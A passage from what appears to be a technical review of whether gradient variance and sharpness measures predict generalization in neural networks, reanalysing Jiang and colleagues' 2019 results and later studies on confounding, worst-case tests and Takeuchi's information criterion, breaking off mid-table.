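$$\Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i = \text{mean } \tau \text{ over the 729 groups for hyperparameter } i$$

The measure that knows only depth does well on one of the seven averages and has a Ψ of just 0.11.

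Their other test uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another when some facts are already known. In a random pair of networks, each is about equally likely to have the larger generalization gap. If a measure orders 65.6% of pairs correctly, knowing which network has the higher measure removes about 7% of that uncertainty, whereas a perfect measure would remove all of it.

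The test then supposes that someone already knows the values of one or two hyperparameters for both networks, and finds how much the measure adds. The number of weights shows how this works. It removes 2% of the uncertainty by itself, but it adds nothing once depth and width are known, because they determine it. The score of a measure is the smallest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters:

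$$\mathcal{K}(\mu) = \min_{|S|\le 2}\frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}$$

Here $V_\mu$ indicates which network of the pair has the higher measure, and $V_g$ indicates which has the larger gap. $U_S$ holds the known hyperparameter values, $I$ is mutual information, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty.

Fixing all seven hyperparameters would leave only one network per setting, with nothing to compare it to. The test can therefore fail to detect that a measure merely stands in for three or more hyperparameters. This matters for gradient variance because its equilibrium value at a given excess loss depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the optimizer.

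### Results by hyperparameter

The table shows the average τ for each hyperparameter in all the experiments. The second column gives the main result as the share of pairs in the right order. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Hyperparameter varied | Main experiment | Pairs in the right order | Mean of five runs | SVHN | Stopped at a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
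| Batch size | 0.452 | 73% | 0.366 (0.045) | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Dropout | 0.119 | 56% | 0.004 (0.060) | −0.186 | 0.351 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 71% | 0.307 (0.063) | 0.246 | 0.371 |
| Depth | 0.141 | 57% | 0.081 (0.034) | 0.034 | 0.273 |
| Optimizer | 0.245 | 62% | 0.177 (0.039) | 0.171 | 0.104 |
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 72% | 0.449 (0.024) | 0.321 | −0.065 |
| Width | 0.230 | 62% | 0.162 (0.036) | 0.115 | 0.025 |
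| Ψ | 0.292 | 65% | 0.221 (0.017) | 0.131 | 0.166 |
| Overall τ | 0.311 | 66% | 0.252 (0.031) | 0.059 | 0.354 |

Jiang and colleagues called final gradient variance "surprisingly predictive" and stressed that it was "positively correlated across every type of hyperparameter". They believed they were the first to observe this.

The main experiment supports that statement, but the other experiments do not. Over the five runs, the average τ for dropout was 0.004, and the standard deviation was 15 times as large. On SVHN, τ for dropout was −0.186, so networks with more gradient noise tended to generalize better when only dropout varied. With a stopping loss of 0.1, τ for weight decay was slightly negative.

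The correlation was positive in every column for batch size, learning rate, depth, optimizer and width, though it was sometimes tiny. If a measure ordered networks at random, its average over 729 groups would typically differ from zero by about 0.024, so the values for depth on SVHN (0.034) and for width at a loss of 0.1 (0.025) are compatible with no relationship. The correlation for learning rate was the most consistent, never falling below 0.24.

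### The main experiment was probably an unusual run

The main result of 0.311 is well above the five-run average of 0.252. In the main experiment, the correlation was also above average for six of the seven hyperparameters, usually by about 1.9 standard deviations.

One of five numbers can lie at most two standard deviations from their mean (if the variance is computed by dividing by five), and it gets there only when the other four are equal. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the main experiment is one of the five runs. If it is, the other four must have agreed closely with each other for it to lie that far from the mean. Removing the main experiment from the five-run means then gives averages for the other four of 0.237 for the overall τ, 0.203 for Ψ and −0.025 for the dropout τ.

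Other measures did not shift in the same way. The best sharpness measure had an overall τ of 0.484 in the main experiment and 0.481 on average. So the networks were probably similar in all the runs, and the estimates of gradient variance differed. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The standard deviation of 0.017 for Ψ is also too low. It is correct only if the errors for the seven hyperparameters are independent, but in the main experiment nearly all of them went in the same direction. If they always moved together, the standard deviation would be 0.043. A fair summary for CIFAR-10 is a Ψ a little over 0.2, so the measure correctly orders about 60% of the pairs that differ in one hyperparameter.

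### SVHN and the higher stopping loss

Depth matters even more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. When two networks differed only in depth, the deeper one always had the smaller generalization gap, and a ranking by depth alone has an overall τ of 0.62. Gradient variance hardly tracked depth, which helps explain why its overall τ was only 0.059, meaning it put 53% of pairs in the right order. The best sharpness measure tracked depth almost perfectly and had an overall τ of 0.568.

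The SVHN figures come from a single run, so they are less certain than the CIFAR-10 averages. But the SVHN value for dropout differs from zero by about three times the standard deviation between CIFAR-10 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1, the overall τ was higher than in the main experiment, at 0.354, but Ψ was much lower. The measure ranked networks better when depth or dropout rate varied, but had almost no predictive value when batch size, weight decay or width varied. This is further evidence that a single correlation can hide large changes in what a measure detects. One sentence in the appendix gives 0.1 as the default stopping loss for all the results, probably by mistake, since the main text gives 0.01 and only one table is labelled as using 0.1.

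### Comparison with other predictors

The next table compares gradient variance with other measures in the main experiment. It also includes two "noisy oracles", which rank the networks by their true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points.

| Predictor | Overall τ | Ψ | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
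| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Final gradient variance | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Final training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Oracle with 2 points of noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| Oracle with 5 points of noise | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The best sharpness measure reflects how large a worst-case change to the weights, in proportion to each weight's size, a network tolerates before its training error exceeds 10%. It beat gradient variance for all seven hyperparameters. Almost half of the difference in Ψ comes from depth, where the sharpness measure scored 0.824 and gradient variance scored 0.141. To compute the path norm, one squares every weight, gives the network an input of all ones, and sums the outputs. Like gradient variance and the sharpness measure, the path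 norm had a positive correlation for every hyperparameter.

Final gradient variance ranked tenth by Ψ in the full table for the main experiment and seventeenth in the table of five-run averages, which includes a few more measures. It still ranked far above many measures from learning theory, including several products of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, which had strongly negative correlations.

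Gradient variance did better in the mutual information test. When the hyperparameters alone give even odds on which of two networks generalizes better, its score of 0.033 corresponds to ordering about 61% of pairs correctly, compared with about 64% for the best sharpness measure. Among measures that rank networks in the intended direction, only three scored higher: the best sharpness measure, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input image (0.043), and a measure of tolerance to random disturbances of the weights (0.034). The test ignores direction, so some measures with strongly negative correlations also have high scores.

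The variance after one epoch was a poor predictor mainly because of depth, for which its τ was −0.517. Deeper networks had more scattered gradients early in training but ended with smaller generalization gaps. For dropout, the early variance predicted better than the final variance (τ of 0.378 compared with 0.119). On SVHN, the early variance also had a higher overall τ (0.122 compared with 0.059), but a lower Ψ.

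Comparing the measure with the oracles gives a sense of how informative it is in practice. If a network has a test error of 20%, an estimate of that error from 64 held-out images has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and 400 images reduce it to 2 points. By Ψ, the final gradient variance in the main experiment was a slightly better guide than 64 held-out images. By overall τ it was worse, falling between the 5-point oracle and a 10-point oracle (τ = 0.241), which corresponds to about 16 images. A proper test set is a better way to estimate test error, but the study's purpose was to find properties of the trained network that might explain generalization.

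Simple rules of thumb are another useful comparison. Jiang and colleagues wrote down how practitioners would expect the generalization gap to change with each hyperparameter, such as a smaller gap with more dropout or a higher learning rate.

| Hyperparameter varied | τ of the rule of thumb | τ of final gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.452 |
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.119 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.427 |
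| Depth | 0.909 | 0.141 |
| Optimizer | −0.055 | 0.245 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.432 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.230 |

For five of the seven hyperparameters, the setting predicts generalization better than the final gradient variance does. The exceptions are the optimizer and the width, for which the rules of thumb about which setting generalizes better are weak or wrong. Gradient variance is still useful because it lets us compare any two networks, whereas each rule applies only to networks that differ in the hyperparameter it covers.

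### How much of the correlation comes from the final loss?

The networks stopped at slightly different training losses, which could explain some of the measure's successes and failures. Jiang and colleagues include the final loss as a separate predictor in their tables, which allows a rough check. A positive τ for the loss means that networks with a higher final loss tended to have larger generalization gaps.

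| Hyperparameter varied | Predictor | Main experiment | Stopped at a loss of 0.1 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Final loss | 0.440 | 0.145 | 0.092 |
| Batch size | Gradient variance | 0.452 | 0.101 | 0.213 |
| Dropout | Final loss | −0.402 | −0.110 | −0.409 |
| Dropout | Gradient variance | 0.119 | 0.351 | −0.186 |
| Learning rate | Final loss | 0.140 | −0.063 | −0.004 |
| Learning rate | Gradient variance | 0.427 | 0.371 | 0.246 |

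In the main experiment, the final loss predicted the generalization gap across batch sizes almost as well as gradient variance did. Both were much weaker predictors when training stopped at a loss of 0.1. Gradient variance may therefore have predicted the gap across batch sizes partly because networks trained with smaller batches ended at a slightly lower loss.

Differences in final loss made gradient variance a worse predictor of generalization across dropout rates. Networks with more dropout had smaller generalization gaps but tended to stop at a higher loss, which would raise their gradient variance. Gradient variance did best in the experiment that stopped at a loss of 0.1, where this pattern was weakest. If dropout was on during the measurement, that would also have made the predictions worse.

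The final loss can't explain the results for the learning rate, because it had almost no correlation with the generalization gap in two of the three experiments, while gradient variance was clearly correlated with the gap in all three. This is the study's best evidence that gradient variance reflects more than how closely a network fits its training data. The additional factor may be the learning rate itself, since the hyperparameter settings alone can determine the gradient variance at equilibrium.

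### Later tests

Later researchers have adopted the study's scoring method, Ψ, more readily than final gradient variance. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) uses Ψ to test measures of how a network groups images within the same class. It compares them with sharpness measures, which it describes as the most promising family from the 2019 study, rather than with gradient variance. The comparison includes versions of the sharpness measures that perturb only the convolution kernels, and these often estimated generalization better than the originals.

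Four of the five people behind the 2019 study also helped organize a public contest on the same problem. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to propose complexity measures that accurately predict how well trained models generalize. The contest was designed to find better measures, not to retest gradient variance. One paper that came out of it, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), uses the representations that networks learn in their internal layers.

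The closest thing to a direct retest of the 2019 experiment is *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, which includes final gradient variance in a benchmark of many measures. It isn't an exact replication, because it takes the variance across minibatches and tests generalization both to new examples from the training distribution and to inputs from a different distribution (covariate shift).

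Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, give a reason to want such a replication. They argue that many measures computed on trained networks are fragile, because small changes in training that barely affect performance can change a measure's value or even reverse its trend. For example, they find that adjusting the learning rate or switching between variants of SGD can reverse the slope of the path norm's learning curve, which shows how the norm changes as the training set grows.

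In the 2019 study, the path norm had a higher overall τ than gradient variance and a positive correlation for every hyperparameter, so a measure can score well there and still have this problem. Zhang and Louis also find that a PAC-Bayes measure, one of a family that bounds the error of networks with randomly disturbed weights, is less sensitive to such changes but misses differences in how complex the data are. The 2019 study never varied the size of the training set, so how gradient variance behaves along a learning curve is an open question.

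### Transformers and language models

The 2019 networks were small by today's standards. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only convolutional classifiers on two image datasets, and that these did not reflect production models. The transformers behind current language models differ in many ways that could matter. For example, training often ends long before a language model fits every example, so its final loss is far above the 0.01 of the 2019 study.

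The closest test on language models is in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which compares checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) that generalize differently. One of its predictors is the logarithm of the trace of the empirical Fisher matrix. The trace equals the per-example gradient variance when the full gradient is zero. But the paper measures it on test examples, where the average gradient may not be close to zero even if training has converged. The checkpoints also differ in loss, whereas the 2019 study took care to remove such differences.

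Each predictor in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* could correlate strongly with generalization on some datasets and poorly on others. The paper concludes that solutions that generalize can be either simple or complex, so a single measure of complexity can't capture generalization. If that is right, gradient variance would have the same problem, but this evidence is only indirect because the methods differ.

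Sharpness has also done poorly on transformers. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tested several measures on GPT-2 and found that classical sharpness did not reliably predict generalization. With AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the generalization gap, so sharper solutions tended to have smaller gaps. The paper's own measure, derived from the dynamics of training, did better.

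That experiment did not measure gradient variance, which can differ from curvature under cross-entropy. But the argument for using gradient variance relies on flatter solutions generalizing better, and in that experiment they tended to generalize worse. If gradient variance does predict generalization in such a model, it must do so for some other reason.

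## Is the correlation evidence of a cause?

The 2019 correlation is only weak evidence that low gradient noise causes good generalization. Settings such as the learning rate can separately affect gradient variance and the generalization gap, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Later experiments found that sharpness, which gradient variance was meant to measure, is often more closely related to the training settings than to performance on unseen data.

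### How a training setting can produce the correlation

Suppose a higher learning rate narrows the generalization gap by leading a network to learn simpler patterns, and also limits gradient noise at the end of training. The table pairs made-up gaps with the equilibrium variances for SGD at a batch size of 32 and an excess loss of 0.01.

| Learning rate | Gradient variance per example | Generalization gap |
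|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 10 points |
| 0.032 | 40 | 12 points |
| 0.01 | 128 | 14 points |

In this scenario, Kendall's τ between the variance and the gap is 1, although the variance has no effect on the gap. Halving the variance without changing the learning rate or anything else would leave the gap the same. The learning rate is a confounder, a common cause of both quantities that makes them move together.

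The score Ψ does not remove this problem, because it compares networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and that hyperparameter can itself be the confounder. In the example, all the other settings are equal and τ is still 1.

The 2019 study varied seven hyperparameters, but some of them may act through the same confounder. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a large learning rate improves generalization, the benefit is closely linked to the amount of noise in SGD. That noise also depends on the batch size, the momentum and, in networks with normalization layers, the weight decay. In the 2019 study, gradient variance predicted the generalization gap best when weight decay, batch size or learning rate varied, with an average τ over five runs between 0.31 and 0.45. The average was no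 higher than 0.18 for any of the other four hyperparameters. The three best results may therefore all reflect the same effect of SGD noise.

Rescaling a finished network's weights can change its gradient variance without changing any of its predictions, so the variance can't be what determines the generalization gap.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes. One bound on their error grows with the length of the weight vector. Length can predict error because the data affect both, and classes that lie close together require a longer weight vector. But doubling the weights after training does not change the error, because the classifier uses only the sign of its output.

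Gradient variance may still play a causal role during training, because steering the weights towards low variance could lead to a different function that generalizes better.

### What the mutual information test can exclude

Jiang and colleagues designed their conditional mutual information score to look for confounding. A score above zero means that no single hyperparameter or pair of hyperparameters accounts for the whole correlation. Final gradient variance scored 0.033, so its correlation with generalization is not explained entirely by the learning rate, or by the learning rate and batch size together.

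The gradient variance could still be a stand-in for three hyperparameters. Suppose the batch size, learning rate and optimizer together determine both the variance and the generalization gap, and a higher variance always goes with a larger gap. The variance then correctly orders every pair of networks by their gap, including when two of the three settings are known. It gets the maximum score of 1, although it has no effect on the gap and gives no information about it beyond the three settings.

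Conditioning on all seven hyperparameters would work only if there were several networks with different random seeds at each setting.

The score has two other limitations. It averages over the values of the known hyperparameters, so a measure can do badly at one batch size and still score well. It also accounts only for hyperparameters, not for other possible confounders such as the small differences in final training loss between the 2019 networks.

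### Looking at the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues object more generally to averaging over experimental settings. They argue that a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest prediction, so a measure should work in every setting, not just most.

To test this, they trained 10 networks with different random seeds at each of 1,000 settings, and discarded 300 of the 10,000 because they didn't fit the training data closely enough. The architecture and the stopping loss of 0.01 were like those of the 2019 study. They varied the learning rate (0.001 to 0.01), the depth (two to six blocks), the width (200 to 400 channels), the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and the size of the training set (6,250 to 50,000 images).

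They call a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter an environment. For example, one environment compares networks of two and three blocks with everything else equal. The sign-error of a measure in an environment is the share of network pairs that it puts in the wrong order, and the robust sign-error is the highest value over all environments $e$:

$$\text{robust sign-error} = \max_{e}\; \Pr\nolimits_e(\text{wrong order})$$

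They dropped pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images, and gave the remaining pairs more weight the further apart their gaps were.

Average error and worst-case error can rank measures differently. Suppose measure A orders every pair correctly in 90 environments and every pair wrongly in 10, while measure B orders 30% of the pairs wrongly in each of the 100. A has the lower average error, 0.1 against 0.3, but its robust sign-error is 1, the worst possible value, while B's is 0.3.

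They tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks. None had a better robust sign-error than a coin flip, and every measure had at least one environment in which it was always wrong. The results differed between hyperparameters:

- **Training set size:** Most measures predicted its effect correctly. This is partly by construction, because the formulas divide by the size of the training set.
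- **Depth:** Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, and many were wrong in most environments. On SVHN alone, the path norm was always right.
- **Width:** All measures had a robust sign-error close to 1. Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the noise filter.
- **Learning rate:** Measures based on the size of the weights did best.

Gradient variance was not among the 24 measures. These were the number of weights, a measure of how decisively the network separates the classes, 14 measures based on the norms of the layers' weights, two path norms, and six measures based on how well the network tolerates random disturbances of its weights. The study also held fixed the batch size and weight decay, two of the three hyperparameters for which gradient variance had done best.

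To pass, gradient variance would have to order more than half of the pairs correctly in every environment. The 2019 results suggest it would fail. On SVHN, it had a τ of −0.186 when only dropout varied, so it ordered about 59% of those pairs wrongly. The error in the worst environment is at least as high as the average, so the robust sign-error would be at least 0.59, unless the noise filter changed the figure.

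The CIFAR-10 averages are harder to interpret. When only the batch size varied in the main experiment, gradient variance put 27% of the pairs in the wrong order. The averages don't show whether these errors came from random differences between runs, spread evenly over the environments, which would give a robust sign-error of about 0.27, or from the same environments every time, which would give 1.

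A measure could fail this test and still have a causal effect. Suppose that lowering gradient variance narrows the generalization gap by one point, and that adding dropout raises the variance but narrows the gap by three points through a different mechanism. Gradient variance would then rank networks with different dropout rates in the wrong order. The test therefore shows whether a measure explains generalization by itself across a range of settings. Dziugaite and colleagues say that they do not seek to identify causal relationships.

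### The experimental case against sharpness

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) changed one part of training at a time and measured the effect on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and on test accuracy. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy. Most of the experiments used VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, but the dropout experiments used a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST.

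| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and proportionally larger batches | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Stronger SAM penalty, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM penalty, large batches | Falls | Stays the same or falls slightly |
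| Dropout probability far above 0.2 | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalization at a high learning rate | Stays about the same | Rises |

With large batches, the largest eigenvalue was close to $2/\eta$, the stability limit for gradient descent. The learning rate thus set the sharpness whether or not a higher rate improved generalization. Among networks with similar eigenvalues, those trained with small batches could also be much more accurate.

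These results are stronger evidence than the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues, because ordinary training produced all the solutions. But they concern only the largest eigenvalue, and Kaur and colleagues say the results may not hold for other measures, such as the trace.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether a better definition of sharpness would fix the problem. They used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. Rescaling a network's layers does not change adaptive sharpness, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply. They compared only networks with the same architecture, and tested both transformers and convolutional networks.

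In 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. One version of the sharpness measure separated the networks into two clusters according to whether training had used dropout and a related technique called stochastic depth, but the clusters did not correspond to low and high test error.

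The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Sharpness did not predict their error on ordinary ImageNet images. On three sets of images that differed from these, including sketches and artistic renditions, sharper networks consistently had lower error.

The learning rate may explain this reversal. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions, but they also changed the pretrained features more, and those features work better on shifted images because they come from a much larger dataset. Higher learning rates also went with lower sharpness when Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch, where large learning rates can help. The same link between learning rate and sharpness can therefore produce a positive correlation between sharpness and error in training from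 scratch and a negative one in fine-tuning.

Another experiment removed hyperparameters as a possible confounder by comparing 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. Each was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their error on one set of trick questions varied widely, from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness was no higher than 0.04 on any of the tests. The result is less informative for ordinary test sentences, where the copies were almost equally accurate.

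The ImageNet networks had not necessarily fitted their training data, so the researchers also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had clearly lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation with test error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

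Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a simple model to argue that no definition of sharpness can work for all data. In the model, after suitable rescaling, the average rise in loss around a solution depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case rise depends on the largest one. A solution with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (1, 1, 1, 0), because its sum is 2 rather than 3, but sharper in the worst case, because its maximum is 2 rather than 1. The sum is the better guide to generalization if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if many matter about equally.

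Changing the optimizer can also break the correlation. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained networks to zero error on a small training set, adding different numbers of deliberately mislabelled images to vary how well the networks generalized. With ordinary SGD, flatter solutions tended to generalize better, although the relationship was loose. For a small fully connected network, the correlation broke down when they switched to Adam and, on MNIST, when they switched to Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for flat regions. It weakened less for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

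They found a more reliable predictor, the probability that randomly drawn weights would produce the same function as the trained network. This probability depends only on the function, so rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves it the same. Its correlation with test error also held when the optimizer changed.

Weight decay can improve generalization while making the solution sharper, the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) trained logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, on MNIST for 1,000 epochs. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.0005 increased the validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and the largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7% and again made the solution sharper.

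With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, the weights can keep growing, which makes the predictions more confident and drives both the loss and its curvature towards zero. Weight decay limits this growth, so the curvature stays higher.

### Measures that still correlate

Defenders of flatness reply that the usual measures are the problem. One alternative is the relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues, which combines the curvature with the size of the weights. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the final layer of common image classifiers. In simplified form it is

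$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi_i\rVert^2\sum_{c}\lVert k_c\rVert^2\,p_{ic}(1-p_{ic})$$

where $\phi_i$ is the vector of features that the final layer receives for image $i$, $k_c$ contains the weights for class $c$, and $p_{ic}$ is the predicted probability of that class. A lower value means a flatter solution. Doubling the weights and halving the features leaves $\kappa$ unchanged.

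Across 84 ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between $\kappa$ and the generalization gap (here the difference in loss) was 0.76. It was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.12 for VGG-16.

These experiments don't rule out confounding. The 84 networks differed in optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and those trained with SGD had both flatter solutions and smaller gaps than those trained with AdamW. Each network trained for 30 epochs rather than until it reached a fixed loss, so some could have fit their training data more closely than others. This would affect $\kappa$, because the factor $p_{ic}(1-p_{ic})$ shrinks as predictions become more confident.

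Their data augmentation experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The table gives averages over 20 runs per method. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen image changes, and Mixup blends pairs of images.

| Augmentation | Generalization gap | Relative flatness $\kappa$ | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.584 |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.691 |
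| AutoAugment | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.702 |
| Mixup | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.725 |

Within each group, flatter solutions tended to have smaller gaps. But the group without augmentation had the flattest solutions on average and by far the largest gap. Pooling the four groups could therefore produce a negative correlation between sharpness and gap, even though the correlation within each group is positive. The ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues behaved similarly.

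Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. Their measure for a layer with Hessian eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ is

$$-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\operatorname{tr}H}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where the order $\alpha$ controls how much weight the large eigenvalues get. With four equal eigenvalues the value is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39, and with a single nonzero eigenvalue it is 0, the maximum. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 changes nothing, so rescaling a layer has no effect. It also means that the measure ignores how flat the layer is overall.

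For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the τ between this measure and the gap in loss was between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the layer, while the Hessian's trace had a τ of −0.05. The results were similar on five other combinations of network and dataset, where the trace had a τ between −0.76 and 0.01.

The size of this advantage is uncertain because they reported results for the value of $\alpha$ that gave the highest correlation, though their rule for choosing $\alpha$ from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The networks also differed in learning rate, optimizer and weight decay, so the correlation could again come from these settings.

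Adding a version of the measure to the training objective goes beyond correlation. On CIFAR-10, this raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 92.68% with SGD to 93.69%, slightly above the 93.44% of ordinary SAM. But to save computation, this version replaced the Hessian with the squared entries of the gradient, so the gain can't be attributed to more even curvature.

Researchers continue to propose new ways to summarize the Hessian, such as *Wolkowicz-Styan* bounds. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) reports that the trace and the largest eigenvalue can change without affecting generalization, and proposes another criterion based on the eigenvalues. It compares choosing a checkpoint by this criterion with choosing the one whose largest eigenvalue is lowest, when training on one image dataset and testing on another. The new criterion led to 56.9% accuracy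 against 55.4% in one comparison, and 56.8% against 56.4% in the other. Zhang and Louis ask developers of new measures to check whether small changes in training alter the results.

### What carries over to gradient variance

The confounding problem applies fully to gradient variance, and may be worse there than for curvature. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, training with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 100 gave about the same test accuracy as a rate of 0.025 and batches of 500, although the largest eigenvalue was lower in the second case. The ratio of batch size to learning rate, $B/\eta$, is 20,000 in both. At equilibrium, gradient variance per example depends on this ratio, so it should be the same for both networks, just like the accuracy.

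Gradient variance would therefore predict generalization better than the largest eigenvalue in this experiment. But it would do so even if it had no effect on generalization, because the ratio could determine both.

Large batches would be a harder test of the correlation. At a batch size of 5,000, raising the learning rate stopped improving accuracy, even though it lowers $B/\eta$ and the equilibrium formula therefore predicts a lower gradient variance. If the formula held at this batch size, gradient variance would be misleading in the same way as the largest eigenvalue. It may not hold, because batches of a tenth of the training data add little noise and the network may stop far from equilibrium.

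Granziol's weight decay result doesn't directly apply to gradient variance. Granziol trained for a fixed number of epochs, so networks with less weight decay could reach a lower loss and therefore lower curvature. Gradient variance would be affected in the same way without a fixed stopping loss. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.01, and when only weight decay varied, networks with lower gradient variance tended to have a smaller generalization gap.

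The poor results for the Hessian's trace are harder to apply to gradient variance. Under squared loss, gradient variance follows the trace and should fail in the same ways, but under cross-entropy the two can move in opposite directions. Evidence against the trace is therefore not direct evidence against gradient variance, but it does weaken the original explanation. If networks with a lower trace do not generalize better, a positive correlation for gradient variance must come from something other than average curvature.

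The same gap between the two quantities limits the defenders' reply. Relative flatness and Rényi sharpness correct for the arbitrary scale of the weights, but the 2019 gradient variance does not. The correlations of the first two measures therefore support the idea that some property of the curvature is related to generalization, but they are not evidence that gradient variance measures that property.

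## Does combining noise with curvature predict better?

Takeuchi's information criterion, a classical statistical formula published in 1976, estimates the expected gap between test loss and training loss from the ratio of gradient noise to curvature. It assumes many training examples per weight, whereas most networks have far more weights than examples. Noise-to-curvature ratios have still tracked the gap much better than the Hessian's trace, but mainly when researchers computed the ratios on held-out data. They could also use that data to measure the gap directly.

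### Where the formula comes from

Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimize the average loss over all possible data, and $\hat w$ the weights that minimize the loss on $N$ training examples. If $N$ is large, the two are close, and we can derive the gap between them in four steps.

1. At $w^*$ the average gradient over all possible data is zero, but a random training set gives a slightly different gradient $\hat g$. Its covariance is $\Sigma/N$, just as for a minibatch of $N$ examples.
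2. This gradient moves the minimum of the training loss away from $w^*$ until the curvature cancels it, so $\hat w - w^* \approx -H^{-1}\hat g$.
3. The shift lowers the training loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat g^{\top}H^{-1}\hat g$, which is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})/2N$ on average.
4. The loss over all possible data has its minimum at $w^*$ and about the same curvature, so the shift raises the test loss by the same amount.

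The two losses are equal on average at $w^*$, so the gap is the sum of the two changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}] \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})}{N}$$

If $\Sigma$ and $H$ have the same eigenvectors, the trace is the sum, over those directions, of noise divided by curvature. For the same noise, a sharper direction therefore contributes less to the gap, because noise moves the minimum less where curvature is strong. This is the opposite of what the flat minima hypothesis predicts, although noise usually grows with curvature.

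When the model's probabilities match the data exactly, $\Sigma$ equals $H$ and the trace is the number of weights, $d$. The expected gap is then $d/N$, which is the penalty in the older Akaike information criterion.

### A worked example

For example, a linear regression has 10 weights, 1,000 training examples and a loss of half the squared residual. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the labels contain random noise with variance 1. At the best weights, each example's gradient is minus the input times the noise, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. $H$ is the average outer product of the inputs, so it is also the identity matrix. The trace of $\Sigma H^{-1}$ is therefore 10. Dividing it by the 1,000 examples gives an expected gap of 0.01, between a training loss of about 0.495 and a test loss of about 0.505.

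Doubling all the inputs halves the best weights and leaves the predictions unchanged. The table compares this with two changes that do affect the gap.

| Regression | Gradient variance | Hessian trace | $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})$ | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
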